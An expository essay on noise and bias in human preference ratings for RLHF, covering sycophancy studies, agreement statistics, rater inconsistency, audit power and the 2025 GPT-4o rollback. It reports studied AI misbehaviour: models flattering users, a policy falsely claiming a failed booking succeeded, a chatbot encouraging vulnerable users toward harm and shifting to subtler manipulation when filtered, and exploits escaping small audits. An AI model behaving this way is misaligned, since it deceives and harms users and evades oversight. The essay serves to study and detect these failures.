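Sycophancy is the most studied rater error. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2023) analyzed 15,000 comparisons from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF. GPT-4 labeled each pair on 23 features, such as which response was more truthful or better matched the user's beliefs. A logistic regression estimated how much each feature affected the raters' choices.

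The regression correctly predicted 71.3% of choices it hadn't seen, about as many as a reward model with 52 billion parameters. It missed nearly three in ten, so those ratings were noisy or depended on things that neither model captured. Even so, whether a response matched the user's beliefs was consistently one of the strongest predictors of which response raters chose. Raters were also more likely to choose truthful responses.

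No feature changed the chance of winning by more than about 6 percentage points. By the earlier formula, 430 relevant comparisons are enough to detect an advantage of that size, or about 1,700 if a quarter of the labels are flipped. With the settings of the earlier flattery example (λ = 0.25 and a starting share of 10%), optimization would then raise the share of responses with this advantage to 23%.

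To test whether people prefer false answers, Sharma and colleagues wrote prompts in which a user states one of 266 misconceptions. Crowdworkers chose between a correction with an explanation and a persuasive response that agreed with the user. Five people without internet access judged each pair. They usually preferred the correction, but less reliably for harder misconceptions. None of them was the user being agreed with, so vanity can't explain their mistakes, but they may have found the wrong answer convincing.

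Sharma and colleagues suggest pooling more people's preferences as one remedy, but this would help only on misconceptions where most people choose the correction.

Reward models share this weakness. The one used to train Claude 2, which learned from human and AI judgments, preferred the sycophantic response to a bare correction 95% of the time. When the correction came with an explanation, it still preferred the sycophantic response for 45% of the hardest misconceptions. In another test, it chose the best of 4,096 responses from a model instructed to be sycophantic. For the hardest misconceptions, about 75% of its choices were sycophantic, compared with about 25% for a perfect judge.

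But optimization didn't always increase sycophancy. Best-of-n sampling with the same reward model made two kinds of sycophancy less common in an ordinary assistant. Some kinds increased during Claude 2's reinforcement learning, but the policy was already sycophantic when that stage began. Human ratings therefore explain only part of the sycophancy.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* helps explain the mixed results. Its experiments used prompts in which the user suggests a wrong answer, with 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses to each. On roughly 30–40% of the prompts, public reward models scored the agreeing responses higher on average. Best-of-n sampling made sycophancy more common on those prompts and less common on the others. The average rate of sycophancy over all prompts can therefore hide an increase on a large minority of them.

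The same analysis implies that noise can sometimes create sycophancy. Suppose a policy can give one agreeing answer or ten different corrections, and gives each correction equally often. Raters prefer the agreeing answer to nine of the corrections 60% of the time, but the tenth correction is excellent and beats it 99% of the time. The average advantage of agreeing, in log odds, is

(9 × 0.41 − 4.60) / 10 = −0.09

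so, by the condition in the opening section, weak optimization makes agreement rarer. If a quarter of the labels are flipped, 60% becomes 55% and 99% becomes 74.5%. The average advantage is now +0.07, so agreement spreads, although the raters' preferences haven't changed. The flips have shrunk the one large gap that held agreement back. (Strong optimization would still find the excellent correction.) These numbers are invented, but they are a clear counterexample to the idea that noise always protects against a shared bias.

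In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) tested 13 checkpoints (saved versions) from five families of open models, taken at different stages of training. The tendency to drop a stated answer when the user objects was largely absent from base models, which had learned only to predict text, but present in every model with further training. When the user's objection named an alternative, most of the models with further training gave up firmly held answers as often as loosely held ones.

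This fits the view that later training causes the behavior, but it doesn't isolate the effect of ratings, because the later stages include supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates example answers, as well as preference optimization. Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) also object in *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* that research on sycophancy doesn't evaluate how people perceive the responses. A test that counts changed answers can show that a model gives in too easily, but finding out whether raters reward it for giving in requires asking raters.

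### A susceptible minority

When users rate their own conversations, training can exploit even an error that few of them make. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained language models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by language models. The ratings trained the policy directly, without a separate reward model.

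In one setting, an assistant tried to book a ticket and the booking system returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users tended to give bad ratings when the assistant mentioned the error, so it learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. As with the robot hand, all the raters lacked the same information, so adding more raters would not have helped.

In another setting, Williams and colleagues had users tell a therapy chatbot that they wanted to do something harmful, such as return to drug use. They made some users "gameable", meaning these users rewarded the chatbot for encouraging them, while the rest rewarded sound advice. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to recognize them from details of their background and encouraged them, while giving nearly everyone else appropriate advice.

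Suppose gameable users approve only of encouragement and the others only of sound advice. Encouraging everyone gets approval 2% of the time and giving everyone sound advice gets it 98% of the time, but a policy that can tell the groups apart gets it every time. In the opening section's notation, the gameable users' error belongs to b, the rater-specific part that cancels in a large panel. It doesn't cancel here, because each user rates only their own conversation, and the conversation gives the policy clues about who is rating. The error is therefore systematic for a policy that can use those clues, even though it looks like noise across the population.

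More raters would have helped in this case if they had rated the same conversations, since 98% of them would have objected. Williams and colleagues tried something similar by having another language model remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often reduced the harm, but in the booking task the policy switched from lying to discouraging users from booking, which is harder to detect. Adding ordinary safety data didn't help much, even at 75% of the training data.

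The model's average behavior showed little sign of the exploitation. When 2% of users were gameable, the trained model scored no differently from the original on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity. Even when every user was gameable, the scores often didn't change.

We can't learn from the experiment how many real users would reward such behavior, or how noisy their ratings would be. Its gameable users were also designed to be easy to recognize, though the researchers report that the result didn't depend on telling the policy that these users were gullible. In 2025, OpenAI withdrew a flattering GPT-4o update (covered in a later section), which suggests that feedback from real users can have harmful effects too.

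Paid raters should be harder to exploit in this way. A policy usually has no information about the person who will rate its answer, so it can learn only what works on raters in general. Williams and colleagues point out an exception when raters hold the conversations themselves, as they did for HH-RLHF. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* conjectures that such data will produce more sycophantic models, because a rater who shares the mistake in a prompt will tend to prefer the answer that agrees with it. One could test this by having the original raters and a separate group judge the same conversations, and comparing how often each prefers agreement to correction.

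## What agreement statistics show about noise and bias

In the experiments on misleading answers, researchers knew which answers were right. Developers who collect preference data usually don't, so they look at how often raters agree. High agreement suggests that the ratings contain little random error, but the raters could still be wrong. Low agreement doesn't show that they are making mistakes.

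### Correcting agreement for chance

The simplest statistic is percentage agreement, the share of items to which two raters give the same label. It can be high even when the raters ignore the content. Suppose two raters screen responses for safety without reading them, and each marks a random 95% as safe. On average, they both choose "safe" for 90.25% of the responses and both choose "unsafe" for 0.25%, so they agree on 90.5%.

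Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often two raters would agree if each kept their usual mix of labels but assigned them without looking at the items. For the safety raters, chance agreement and observed agreement are both 90.5%, so κ is 0. Raters who always agree have a κ of 1.

Plain κ treats all disagreements alike. On a graded scale, researchers often use quadratic weights, which weight each disagreement by the square of its size. If one rater thinks response A is slightly better and another sees a tie, they are one step apart and the disagreement counts as 1. If one thinks A is much better and the other thinks B is much better, they are four steps apart and the disagreement counts as 16.

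Krippendorff's alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. It handles any number of raters, even when some skip items. *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics* (Artstein and Poesio, 2008) sets out the mathematics and assumptions behind alpha and other agreement statistics. By a common rule of thumb, 0.8 or above is good, 0.67 to 0.8 is tolerable, and anything lower is suspect.

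κ compares raters only with each other, so it can't measure accuracy. People sometimes treat it as if it could. For example, Craggs and McGee Wood (2005) cite a coding manual that describes κ as a way to "assess labelling accuracy".

### Agreement without accuracy

Suppose two raters each pick the longer of two answers 95% of the time, and length has nothing to do with quality. The longer answer comes first in half the comparisons, so chance agreement is 50%. Both raters pick the longer answer in 90.25% of comparisons and the shorter one in 0.25%, so they agree on 90.5%, the same rate as the safety raters. But κ is now (0.905 − 0.5)/0.5, or 0.81.

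Two other raters each pick the better answer 75% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. The better answer also comes first half the time. They agree on 0.75² + 0.25², or 62.5%, of comparisons, which gives a κ of 0.25. By the rule of thumb, a developer would keep the first pair's ratings and throw away the second pair's:

| | Raters who follow length | Raters who are right 75% of the time |
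|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 90.5% | 62.5% |
| κ | 0.81 | 0.25 |
| One rater is right | 50% | 75% |
| A majority of 25 is right | 50% | 99.7% |
| New labels that an ideal reward model predicts | 95% | 75% |
| How often that reward model is right about quality | 50% | 100% |

The reward model's test accuracy is also misleading here, since a model that always prefers the longer answer scores 95%, while one that judges quality perfectly scores 75%.

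A little algebra shows why κ can't distinguish the two cases. If a share p of raters prefers response A, two random raters agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², which equals ½ + 2(p − ½)². When chance agreement is 50%, κ is therefore

κ = 4 × the average of (p − ½)² over all comparisons

Squaring removes the sign, so κ is the same whether raters lean toward the better response or the worse one. In the earlier panel example, each rater had a 60% chance of being right on ordinary comparisons and a 40% chance on misleading ones. κ is 0.04 in both cases, so it would not have changed when the policy learned to write misleading answers and the panel's accuracy fell from 71% to 29%.

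Random flips multiply each lead by 1 − 2ε, so they multiply κ by (1 − 2ε)². Flipping a quarter of the labels therefore divides κ by four, and by the earlier flip formula, a developer then needs about four times as many labels. So κ helps a developer decide how many ratings to buy.

A low κ does not protect against exploits, though. If a compliment wins 60% of comparisons between otherwise equal answers, κ on those comparisons is only 0.04, which a developer could easily mistake for guessing. By the earlier calculation, about 155 comparisons are enough to show that compliments win more often than not.

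### Patterns in the disagreement

In 1980, Krippendorff argued that researchers who analyze the content of texts should use the 0.8 threshold, provided that the disagreement was random. Reidsma and Carletta (2008), in *Reliability Measurement without Limits*, tested how non-random disagreement affects machine learning. They simulated 3,000 items, each with a feature that partly predicted which of five labels was correct, and corrupted the labels to imitate a human coder's mistakes. They trained a small neural network on 2,000 items and tested it on the other 1,000, first against the corrupted labels and then against the true ones.

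When the coder's mistakes were random, the network did not learn them, even when κ was very low. It was more accurate on the true labels than on the corrupted ones, because some of its apparent failures were the coder's mistakes.

In the second version, the coder overused one label. At low values of κ, the network learned to overuse it too, and its measured accuracy was higher than its real accuracy because the test labels contained the same mistakes. When the feature predicted the true label very well, this happened only below a κ of about 0.55. When the relationship between the feature and the true label was moderate or strong, it happened in the range of κ that researchers usually tolerate, and when the relationship was weak, it could happen even above 0.8.

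Preference data is most worrying when the signal of quality is weak. If few raters can tell which of two medical answers is correct, the labels contain only a faint signal of quality, and even a mild habit, such as favoring confident answers, can outweigh it.

Reidsma and Carletta suggest checking for patterned errors by taking only the items on which two coders disagree and testing whether one coder's labels predict the other's. If the disagreement is random, they shouldn't. The check needs at least three possible labels, because when coders choose between only two responses and disagree, one must have chosen A and the other B, so their labels always predict each other.

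It also can't find a mistake that both coders make, because they agree on those items.

### Agreement in real preference data

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diverging Preferences*, obtained the individual ratings behind two datasets that had previously been available only with the ratings combined. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs of responses, with four annotators for each pair. HelpSteer2 has about 12,000, with three to five annotators. The researchers called a pair diverging if annotators disagreed about which response was better, unless all of them saw at most a slight difference:

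| Dataset | Quadratic-weighted κ | Diverging pairs |
|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | 0.268 | 39% |
| HelpSteer2 | 0.389 | 24% |

Both values of κ are far below 0.67. If they were unweighted κ on balanced comparisons that all split raters in the same proportion, the formula above would put about 76% of raters on the more popular side in MultiPref and 81% in HelpSteer2. The quadratic weights make this only a rough translation. The two values may differ partly because MultiPref's annotators compared two responses directly, while HelpSteer2's scored each response separately and the researchers took the difference.

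A smaller comparison suggests that many disagreements are about whether there is any difference between the responses. In *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs*, Yan, Lou and colleagues (2024) had a group of trained in-house annotators and a group hired from the public judge the same 209 pairs. Each group could prefer either response or call them equal. Their verdicts matched on 70% of pairs and were opposite on only 4.5%. On the remaining quarter, one group called the responses equal and the other preferred one. If the three verdicts were about equally common, κ would be about 0.55.

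With pairs that one group called equal apparently left out, the match rate was 77% and the rate of opposite verdicts was 6.5%.

Yan and colleagues also compared GPT-4 with the human annotators on 85 pairs, chosen mainly from cases where the trained and untrained groups had disagreed. GPT-4 matched the trained group more often than the untrained group, 64% of the time compared with 44%. They present the 64% as worse than the 70% match rate between the two human groups, but the 70% was not measured on these mostly disputed pairs.

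Neither group's verdicts are an anchor. The trained annotators presumably catch more factual mistakes, but the comparison can't show which mistakes both groups make.

### What raters disagree about

Zhang and colleagues read samples of the diverging pairs and sorted the likely causes into ten categories. A pair could have several causes, so the percentages add up to more than 100. These are the most relevant ones:

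| Likely cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and amount of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Ambiguous request | 20% | 22% |
| Taste in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Factual and other errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

The researchers conclude that most disagreement comes from differences in what people want, not from rating mistakes. This is plausible for a question such as whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift, where one response had 356 words and the other 53. But the researchers inferred the causes from the responses, and three of them who labeled the same pairs didn't always agree (κ was just under 0.6).

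A difference in taste can still produce an exploit. Zhang and colleagues note that individuals often disagree about length, although earlier work found that raters as a group tend to prefer longer responses. If 60% of people prefer a longer answer, the other 40% may sincerely want a shorter one. A policy that pads every answer gains reward anyway, and it gives the 40% longer answers than they wanted.

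Developers often strengthen a preference for longer answers by taking a majority vote before they train the reward model, because voting discards the dissenting labels that would have kept the reward gap small. If 60% of individual labels favor the longer answer, the implied reward gap is 0.41. A majority of five independent raters picks the longer answer 68% of the time, which implies a gap of 0.77.

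Zhang and colleagues found that reward models treat contested choices as fairly settled. One model, trained on HelpSteer2's combined scores, rated the two responses an average of 1.57 points apart when annotators agreed on a winner and 0.86 points apart when most of them saw a tie. When annotators disagreed, the average gap was 1.22, so the model was less decisive than when they agreed. But the gap was wider, at 1.34, when some annotators strongly preferred one response and others strongly preferred the other.

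Training on every annotator's label made reward models less decisive in general, but they still couldn't tell contested pairs from agreed ones. The researchers addressed this with a reward model that predicts a range of scores for each response instead of one number. Given one contested pair and one agreed pair, this model was 16 percentage points more likely than a standard one to rank the contested pair as more divisive.

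### Hidden context

A reward model has to give each response a single score, even when annotators disagree because they want different things. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) analyzes how it does so. The paper uses "hidden context" to mean anything that affects a rater's choice but isn't available to the reward model, such as the rater's identity, the instructions the rater received, or a random slip of judgment.

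In their example, a company trains a chatbot to advise high-school students on college admissions. Most of the company's customers have high incomes, so they prefer other content to information about the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students, and the chatbot learns to mention the grant less.

Suppose 80% of the students gain 1 point more from essay tips than from information about the grant, while the other 20% gain 20 points more from the information. If every student votes for what helps them most, essay tips win 80% of the time and get a reward 1.4 points higher. On average, though, students gain 3.2 points more from the information (0.2 × 20 − 0.8 × 1).

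If the two options appeared in random order, κ would be 0.36, close to HelpSteer2's value. It would also be 0.36 if all the students wanted essay tips and each chose the wrong answer by accident a fifth of the time. A reward model trained on the choices would be identical in both cases, even though nobody made a mistake in the first and all the disagreement in the second was noise.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that fitting the Bradley-Terry formula ranks responses by their Borda count, which is the share of raters who prefer a response to an alternative, averaged over all the alternatives. The theorem assumes that data is unlimited and that every pair is equally likely to be compared.

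This ranking can conflict with a majority vote. Suppose 60% of raters rank a short explanation first, a medium one second and a long one last, while the other 40% rank them medium, long, short:

| | Wins against short | Wins against medium | Wins against long | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Medium | 40% | | 100% | 70% |
| Long | 40% | 0% | | 20% |

The medium explanation gets the highest reward, although 60% of raters prefer the short one. Without the long explanation in the data, the short one would get the highest reward. A reward can therefore depend on which other explanations the raters saw.

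It also gives raters a reason to misreport their preferences. If the 60% pretended to like the medium explanation least, its average would fall to 40% and the short one would win. Such votes would be systematic errors, and readers couldn't use κ to distinguish them from honest differences of opinion.

Hidden context can come from the developers. In one part of HH-RLHF, raters preferred helpful and honest responses, and in another they preferred responses that didn't comply with harmful requests. Siththaranjan and colleagues used both parts to train a reward model that predicts a distribution of scores, and it detected where the two goals conflicted. Many jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, set helpfulness against harmlessness, so penalizing responses with widely spread scores made the reward model much less likely to prefer the harmful response.

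### When raters contradict themselves

Asking the same person twice can separate two kinds of disagreement that κ combines. In the notation of the opening section, and assuming that the parts of a rating are uncorrelated, the correlations between repeated ratings are

different raters: Var(q + s) / total variance

same rater twice: (Var(q + s) + Var(b)) / total variance

Suppose the correlation between different raters is 0.4 and the correlation between one rater's repeated ratings is 0.7. Then 40% of the variance is common to all raters, 30% reflects lasting differences between them, and 30% changes from one occasion to the next. The crowdworkers' variance of 0.35 in AlpacaFarm combines the last two components. The common 40% includes both differences in quality and errors that raters share.

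Few datasets include such repeats. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, looked for the closest substitute in two that let them match ratings by the same person. PRISM contains scores for chatbot responses, and PluriHarms contains ratings of how harmful a prompt is, on a scale from 0 to 100. The researchers found pairs of similar prompts that the same annotator had rated and called the ratings inconsistent if they differed by at least 15 points:

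| Dataset | Inconsistent pairs | Median annotator's rate |
|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 136 of 683 (20%) | 56% |
| PluriHarms | 240 of 673 (36%) | 37% |

Both sets of figures probably overstate how often people contradict themselves. Of the 136 inconsistent pairs in PRISM, only 65 involved the same response, and only 44 of those also involved the same model. An annotator who scores two different answers differently hasn't contradicted herself. The median of 56% may have the same problem, because it is close to the 55% rate in a much larger pool of 43,933 pairs that the researchers matched by prompt.

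In PluriHarms, four of the seven pairs of prompts differed in substance, so annotators had good reason to rate the two prompts differently. The researchers judged that the other three pairs differed only in wording. Annotators' ratings of those three pairs differed by more than 15 points in 29% of cases and by more than 30 points in 17%.

Ratings in PRISM's 44 strict repeats were unstable, differing by 35 points on average. One annotator rated the same polite reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. Another rated an accurate explanation of geocaching rules at both 89 and 15. Ghafouri and colleagues classified 57% of these cases as "non-attitudes", ratings from people who had no real preference, and 32% as preferences made up on the spot. They acknowledge that the classification required judgment and that two different states of mind could produce the same ratings.

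Repeats like these could show whether ratings of accuracy are noisier than ratings of tone. Of the 44 inconsistent repeats, eight involved factual questions and 18 involved greetings and similar exchanges. But we can't compare the error rates without knowing how many repeats of each kind were consistent.

Ghafouri and colleagues also argue that inconsistent annotators tend to rate prompts as less harmful. They gave each PluriHarms annotator an inconsistency ratio and split them at the median. The more consistent half rated prompts 13.19 points more harmful on average, and the correlation between the ratio and the average harm rating was −0.65. If this is right, inconsistent annotators bias harm ratings downward as well as adding scatter.

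The ratio compares how much an annotator's ratings vary across different prompts on one theme with how much they vary across random prompts. It doesn't measure whether annotators would give the same prompt the same rating twice. An annotator who rates a mild question about self-harm at 20 and a dangerous one at 90 gets a higher ratio than one who rates both at 90, although the first may be judging more carefully. The result shows that annotators who differentiate more within a theme are more lenient on average, which is weaker evidence of biased noise.

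Two of the reworded pairs are more informative. One asked how to reverse-engineer an app to look for security flaws, and the other asked for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls:

| Pair of prompts | Ratings more than 30 points apart | Average harm, first wording | Average harm, second wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| App security | 22% | 48.2 | 49.3 |
| Nuclear reactor | 24% | 79.6 | 64.7 |

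Annotators were about equally inconsistent on the app and the reactor request. But the errors nearly cancel for the app, while the second wording of the reactor request lowers the average by 15 points. Adding annotators would remove the inconsistency for the app but not for the reactor. This is only one example, and a single researcher judged the two reactor prompts equivalent. Someone might reasonably think that asking to "rapidly increase reactivity" sounds more dangerous than asking to maximize power.

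The more consistent half of annotators gave ratings that averaged over 13 points higher than those from the less consistent half. The abstract reports this difference as the shift in average ratings from filtering out inconsistent annotators. But if the halves contributed about the same number of ratings, dropping the less consistent one would raise the overall average by only about 6.6 points. The abstract also reports that filtering flips the majority harm label for 18.6% of prompts.

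To count label flips, Ghafouri and colleagues repeatedly drew five annotators per prompt and called a prompt harmful if most of them rated it above 50. Compared with drawing from everyone, drawing only from the more consistent annotators flipped the labels of 17 prompts, and drawing only from the less consistent ones flipped 11. The researchers don't give the total used to calculate the 18.6%. They also don't report what happens when half the annotators are dropped at random, which would flip some labels near the cutoff too.

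The filter clearly matters, but the researchers say that whether it improves reward models is still an open question. Stricter annotators aren't necessarily more accurate. If the more consistent annotators were all following a crude rule, such as rating any mention of a weapon as harmful, filtering would make that rule more influential.

Noise seems to depend more on the theme than on the annotator. Differences between themes explained over four times as much of the variance in the inconsistency ratio as differences between annotators, and annotators' demographic and psychological traits predicted almost nothing. A developer probably can't solve the problem by removing a few bad raters.

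Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5–8% of items to measure consistency. In their example, 500 repeats add $250 to a $5,000 budget. They also note that consistency doesn't guarantee validity. A rater who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative", or who always picks the longer answer, would pass every repeat test.

### More than one acceptable answer

Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Consensus*, object to treating disagreement as a fault in the data. Their example is the date of Malaysia's independence. The Federation of Malaya became independent in 1957, but Malaysia was formed in 1963, so people can defend either date. A reward model that scores one date higher treats the other as a worse answer, although both are acceptable.

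In one study, 20 Malaysian participants were given prompts about local issues, each with three responses from language models. They could accept any number of the responses and had to explain each decision. Three people judged each of the 107 prompts. On 79% of the prompts, at least two responses were each accepted by a majority, so choosing a single winner would have discarded a response that most people accepted.

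The headline result doesn't show whether participants thoughtfully accepted several views or accepted responses at random. They accepted 65% of all the responses they saw. If each had accepted responses at random at that rate, two or more responses would have won a majority on about 80% of prompts.

Participants' written explanations are better evidence. For a question about using the Malay language in a private company, one accepted response gave practical workplace advice, and another explained the tension between national identity and business customs. The second received fewer votes, but participants gave sensible reasons for accepting it. The researchers describe the study as a diagnostic and don't claim the results represent all of Malaysia.

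Forcing raters to choose between two acceptable answers adds noise, and it may also introduce bias. When raters have no substantive reason to prefer one answer, a slight preference for length or a friendly tone could decide many of these comparisons, and a reward model would learn that preference. This would be consistent with Zhang and colleagues finding length prominent among the causes, although neither study tested this explanation.

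Allowing raters to accept both answers would remove some of this pressure. Some disagreements would still be errors, because the claim that antibiotics kill cold viruses is false however many people accept it. Written reasons can help separate these errors from legitimate disagreements. If the 27% of raters who preferred the plain answer in the opening section had explained that antibiotics don't act on viruses, the developer could have checked that claim.

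## How noise hides exploitation from those who check for it

Most audits don't include raters' written reasons. An auditor, meaning anyone who checks a trained policy for exploits, often has only a few hundred human verdicts. Noise makes exploits harder to find in those verdicts, just as it makes them harder for a policy to learn from ratings, but the policy usually has far more ratings.

### The auditor's budget

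Suppose a policy has learned to replace caveats with compliments. Careful reviewers with reference books prefer the new version to the old one only 45% of the time, whereas they would split evenly if the two were equally good. An auditor pays them for 200 comparisons. To keep false alarms to 5%, the auditor can object only if the new version wins fewer than about 44% of the comparisons, which happens about 41% of the time. The auditor therefore misses this five-point drop in about three cases out of five. If random slips reverse a quarter of the verdicts, the measured drop shrinks to 2.5 points on average, and the auditor misses it in five cases out of six.

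Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, uses a stricter standard, which looks for a difference in either direction and has a 90% chance of finding it. By that standard, detecting a 55% win rate takes about 1,050 judgments. Lee says the budget for a pair of models on Chatbot Arena is typically 500 or fewer, and warns that finding no difference with so few doesn't show that the models are equally good.

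Allocating judgments more cleverly seldom helps. Lee proves that when a small difference is spread evenly over all kinds of prompt, no allocation does much better than proportional sampling. If the difference is concentrated in a few kinds, an auditor can do better by screening every kind briefly and collecting the remaining judgments where the signal is strongest. Most of the comparisons Lee examined had small, evenly spread differences.

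Training can use an enormous number of ratings. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta trained a chatbot on the heart emojis that users leave on its messages. Only about one message in 1,000 gets a heart, but the researchers trained a reward model on a million examples, a tenth of which had hearts. Collecting those 100,000 hearts would take about 100 million messages.

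By the power formula from the earlier section on the cost of exploits, the smallest lead that a one-sided test finds four times out of five is:

| Comparisons | No flips | 25% of labels flipped |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 8.8 points | 17.6 points |
| 1,000 | 3.9 points | 7.9 points |
| 20,000 | 0.9 points | 1.8 points |
| 100,000 | 0.4 points | 0.8 points |

Without flips, a training run with 100,000 comparisons can find exploits of 0.4 to 8.8 points that an auditor with 200 comparisons will probably miss. With flips, that range is 0.8 to 17.6 points. The noise therefore keeps training from finding exploits of 0.4 to 0.8 points, but it also hides exploits of 8.8 to 17.6 points from the auditor. This looks harmful overall, because the larger exploits do more damage.

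The comparison is rough because a policy can drift toward an exploit before the exploit's lead is statistically significant, and because an exploit that gains five points with ordinary raters may lose more or less than five with careful reviewers. An auditor who relies on ordinary raters has a different problem, since those raters like the compliments and will tend to score the exploit as an improvement.

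### When reviewers are expected to disagree

An auditor could also watch how often raters agree. Suppose two raters normally agree on 66% of comparisons, as people did in AlpacaFarm, and the policy then learns to write flattering wrong answers, which turn up in a fifth of the comparisons. As in the opening example, 73% of raters prefer these answers, so two raters agree about them 61% of the time. The overall agreement rate falls from 66% to 65%. The auditor would need about 12,000 comparisons, each rated twice, to detect that fall reliably.

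If raters normally agreed on 95% of comparisons, the same flattering answers would bring the rate down to 88%, and about 85 comparisons would be enough to detect the drop. More than a quarter of raters object to the bad answers in both cases, but when raters already disagree a third of the time, these objections hardly change the overall agreement rate.

The same is true of complaints from expert testers. Suppose three testers out of ten object to a new model. If each tester objects to 30% of harmless updates, three or more will object to a harmless update 62% of the time, so the complaints mean little. If each objects to only 5% of harmless updates, this happens about 1% of the time, and a developer should take the complaints seriously.

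### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI faced a decision of this kind in April 2025, when it was preparing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. It began releasing the update on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday it was clear that the model was flattering users, validating their doubts, fueling their anger and urging them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring an earlier version on Monday.

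OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says that the company "focused too much on short-term feedback". A fuller account published within days, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), says that the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own. These included better use of memory, fresher data, and an added reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". It also says that user feedback can favor agreeable responses and probably amplified the shift toward sycophancy. This was an early assessment, and OpenAI didn't publish an experiment that isolated the effect of the thumbs ratings.

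Before the release, OpenAI had three main kinds of evidence about the model's behavior:

- The offline evaluations, which test a model on fixed datasets, generally looked good. None of the evaluations used to approve releases measured sycophancy.
- In A/B tests, which give different versions to different users, the small number of people who tried the new version seemed to like it.
- Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off. They didn't explicitly flag sycophancy, and some were more concerned about its tone and style.

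OpenAI considered withholding the update based only on the testers' impressions, but released it because of the positive signals from users. It later called that decision "the wrong call".

The A/B test was small, but a larger one would probably have made things worse. The test measured thumbs, side-by-side preferences and usage, and the thumbs were also part of the training reward. If users reward flattery in training, they will reward it again in the test, and a bigger sample only makes their approval more certain. Noise matters more for the testers' evidence. Neither account reports how many testers objected, or how often they object to updates that turn out well, so we can't calculate how strong their warning was. The episode clearly shows a shared error passing through both training and evaluation. It is weaker evidence that rater noise concealed the error, because OpenAI reports no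 measurement of the noise.

The warning sounds more specific in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a *New York Times* investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone reportedly found the version too eager to validate users and to keep conversations going. Three employees said the team set up a chat channel to discuss the version's sycophancy. This is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's statement that sycophancy wasn't explicitly flagged in hands-on testing, unless the channel didn't count as part of the testing.

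The investigation also found that the baseline, the late March version that OpenAI restored, was itself sycophantic. Sam Altman, the chief executive, said that "the last couple of" updates had this fault. An A/B test measures only the difference between two versions, so if each update is a little more flattering than the last, no single test will show how much more flattering the model has become overall.

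Such checks can look very convincing. Han and colleagues used their reward model to score ten versions of Meta's chatbot on a fixed set of 10,000 prompts. The scores correlated at 0.95 with the change in hearts that each version received from real users. They suggest using the score to block releases that would make users less satisfied.

The researchers then trained a policy with a heavy weight on hearts, and real users gave it 28% more of them. Each version in that A/B test answered at least a million prompts. At one heart per thousand messages, that is about 1,000 hearts against 1,280, a difference of roughly six standard errors, which chance does not plausibly explain. But with too much optimization, the chatbot also learned to sign off with lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!". Two separate reward models, one for helpfulness and one for safety, scored the policy lower than before. When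 the researchers read the responses, they noticed the tone had become bubbly. They recommend using the heart score only alongside such independent checks.

### Checks that can separate bias from noise

Repeat ratings, such as those used to measure how often raters contradict themselves, reveal only noise, because raters repeat any error they share. To find a shared error, an auditor needs something that doesn't come from the same raters, such as the two independent anchors described earlier.

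An auditor can also establish the right answer in advance by inserting a known error into a sound response and counting how many raters notice it. Adding a compliment to one of two otherwise identical versions can isolate the compliment's effect. Suppose 80% of raters catch a false claim about antibiotics in a plain answer, but only 50% catch it when the answer also praises the user. Random slips affect both figures, but only the compliment can explain the 30-point difference. With 200 raters for each version, that difference is more than six standard errors, so a modest number of raters is enough when the auditor knows what to look for.

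Medical journals have tested their own reviewers by planting errors in papers. *A guide to performing a peer review of randomised controlled trials* describes a study in which a journal invited 607 peer reviewers to read three published trial reports with nine major errors added. The reviewers found an average of 2.6. *Keep calm and carry on* gives a range of 2.58 to about 3 for the three reports. An editor who knew only that the reviewers agreed with each other would not have discovered how many errors they missed.

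Finding 2.6 errors out of nine means catching 29% of them. If every error were equally hard to spot and reviewers worked independently, three reviewers would find 64% between them and ten would find 97%. But some errors may escape everybody. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave them to a range of AI reviewers. The best caught 71 errors, the worst caught 30, and all of them together caught 93. The seven that none of them caught were all omissions, where Litvak had deleted information instead of inserting a mistake, so an auditor could use another method to check for omissions. But the study tested only AI systems, and it didn't count false alarms, so a reviewer could have caught many errors by objecting to every sentence.

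Slower review by experts can also expose bias, if the cause is haste or ignorance. Time alone may not be enough, since non-experts in the study by Recchia and colleagues grew more confident in wrong answers after doing their own research. An auditor could have experts recheck a random sample of answers that ordinary raters approved. If the experts reject many of them, especially those that contain a compliment, the raters are biased. This check won't reveal errors that the experts also make.

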